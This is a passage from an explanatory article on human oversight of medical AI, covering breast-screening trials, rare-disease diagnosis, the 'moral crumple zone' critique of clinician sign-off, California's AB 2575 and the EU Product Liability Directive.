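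One radiologist and the AI together were at least as good at detecting cancer as the two radiologists, finding 261 cancers compared with 250. The study did not follow up the women whom all three readers had cleared, so it could not count any cancers that all three missed.

The Swedish trial by Lång and colleagues used AI to select which mammograms needed two human readers. The final results, from 2026, covered about 106,000 women. Doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. The difference could have been chance, but it suggests that fewer human readings did not lead to more missed cancers.

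These results support replacing a particular human reading with a particular program, provided that the program has been tested in a large trial and radiologists still decide whom to call back. They give much weaker support for dropping human review of rare-disease suggestions. In breast screening, radiologists answer the same question for every woman, and a biopsy or later follow-up usually shows whether a reading was right. A rare-disease program must choose among thousands of diagnoses, many of which its developers could test on only a few patients.

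Double reading also differs from a rule that two experts must both accept an AI's suggestion, because one reader's concern is enough to start a discussion.

### Does sign-off shift the blame to clinicians?

Critics object that a required signature can make clinicians responsible for a system they have no real means of checking. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, whereas the crumple zone in a car protects the passengers.

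National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, argues that health care workers increasingly have to use AI whose recommendations they cannot independently evaluate or easily override. If a patient is harmed, the developer or the hospital can then blame the worker who accepted the recommendation.

Rare diseases make this problem worse. An analyst may need several hours to find a reason to reject one genetic variant, while a doctor in a clinic may have a few minutes for the whole list of variants. A signature does not show which kind of check took place. The doctor may also lack the knowledge to spot an error, and most of the pathologists who accepted wrong advice in the Asan experiment apparently lacked it.

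Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found in 2022 that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can therefore make a flawed system seem acceptable without making it safer.

In a letter from the California Hospital Association, a group of California hospitals, physicians, insurers and other organisations argues the opposite, that AI merely assists clinicians, who already keep full oversight and responsibility. Keeping a clinician responsible makes sense because someone who knows the patient has to decide whether a suggestion is sound and what to do about it. But the authority to reject an answer is useful only if the clinician has enough time and evidence to recognise that the answer is wrong.

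The group wrote the letter to oppose AB 2575, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2026 with support from the nurses' union. One provision applies when a patient claims that decision-support software caused harm. A company or hospital that developed, modified, selected or deployed the software cannot argue that a clinician's failure to override the output ended its own responsibility. *AB 2575* does not make the developer automatically liable, and the clinician could still be liable too.

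According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version of the bill also barred employers from retaliating against staff who provide direct patient care solely because they had overridden, or relied on, the software's output. It required health facilities to give users written notice about the system.

The bill's opponents warn that workers could harm patients by overriding correct advice without review or supervision. Reviewers sometimes reject correct advice, as the pathologists at Asan did. But a ban on retaliation would not obviously prevent a hospital from asking a colleague to review an override before anyone acts on it.

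European law will limit the same defence. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured patient can claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. The maker's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm. The patient still has to show the software was defective, which may be difficult if it named the wrong disease in one case but is usually accurate.

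Liability rules determine who pays after an injury, but they do not give doctors more time to prevent one. Green proposes requiring institutions to show that human oversight works before they use it to justify an algorithm. For a hospital, this could mean measuring how many wrong suggestions its doctors catch in the time their schedules allow. If they catch too few, the hospital could give them more time, send them fewer suggestions or stop using the program.
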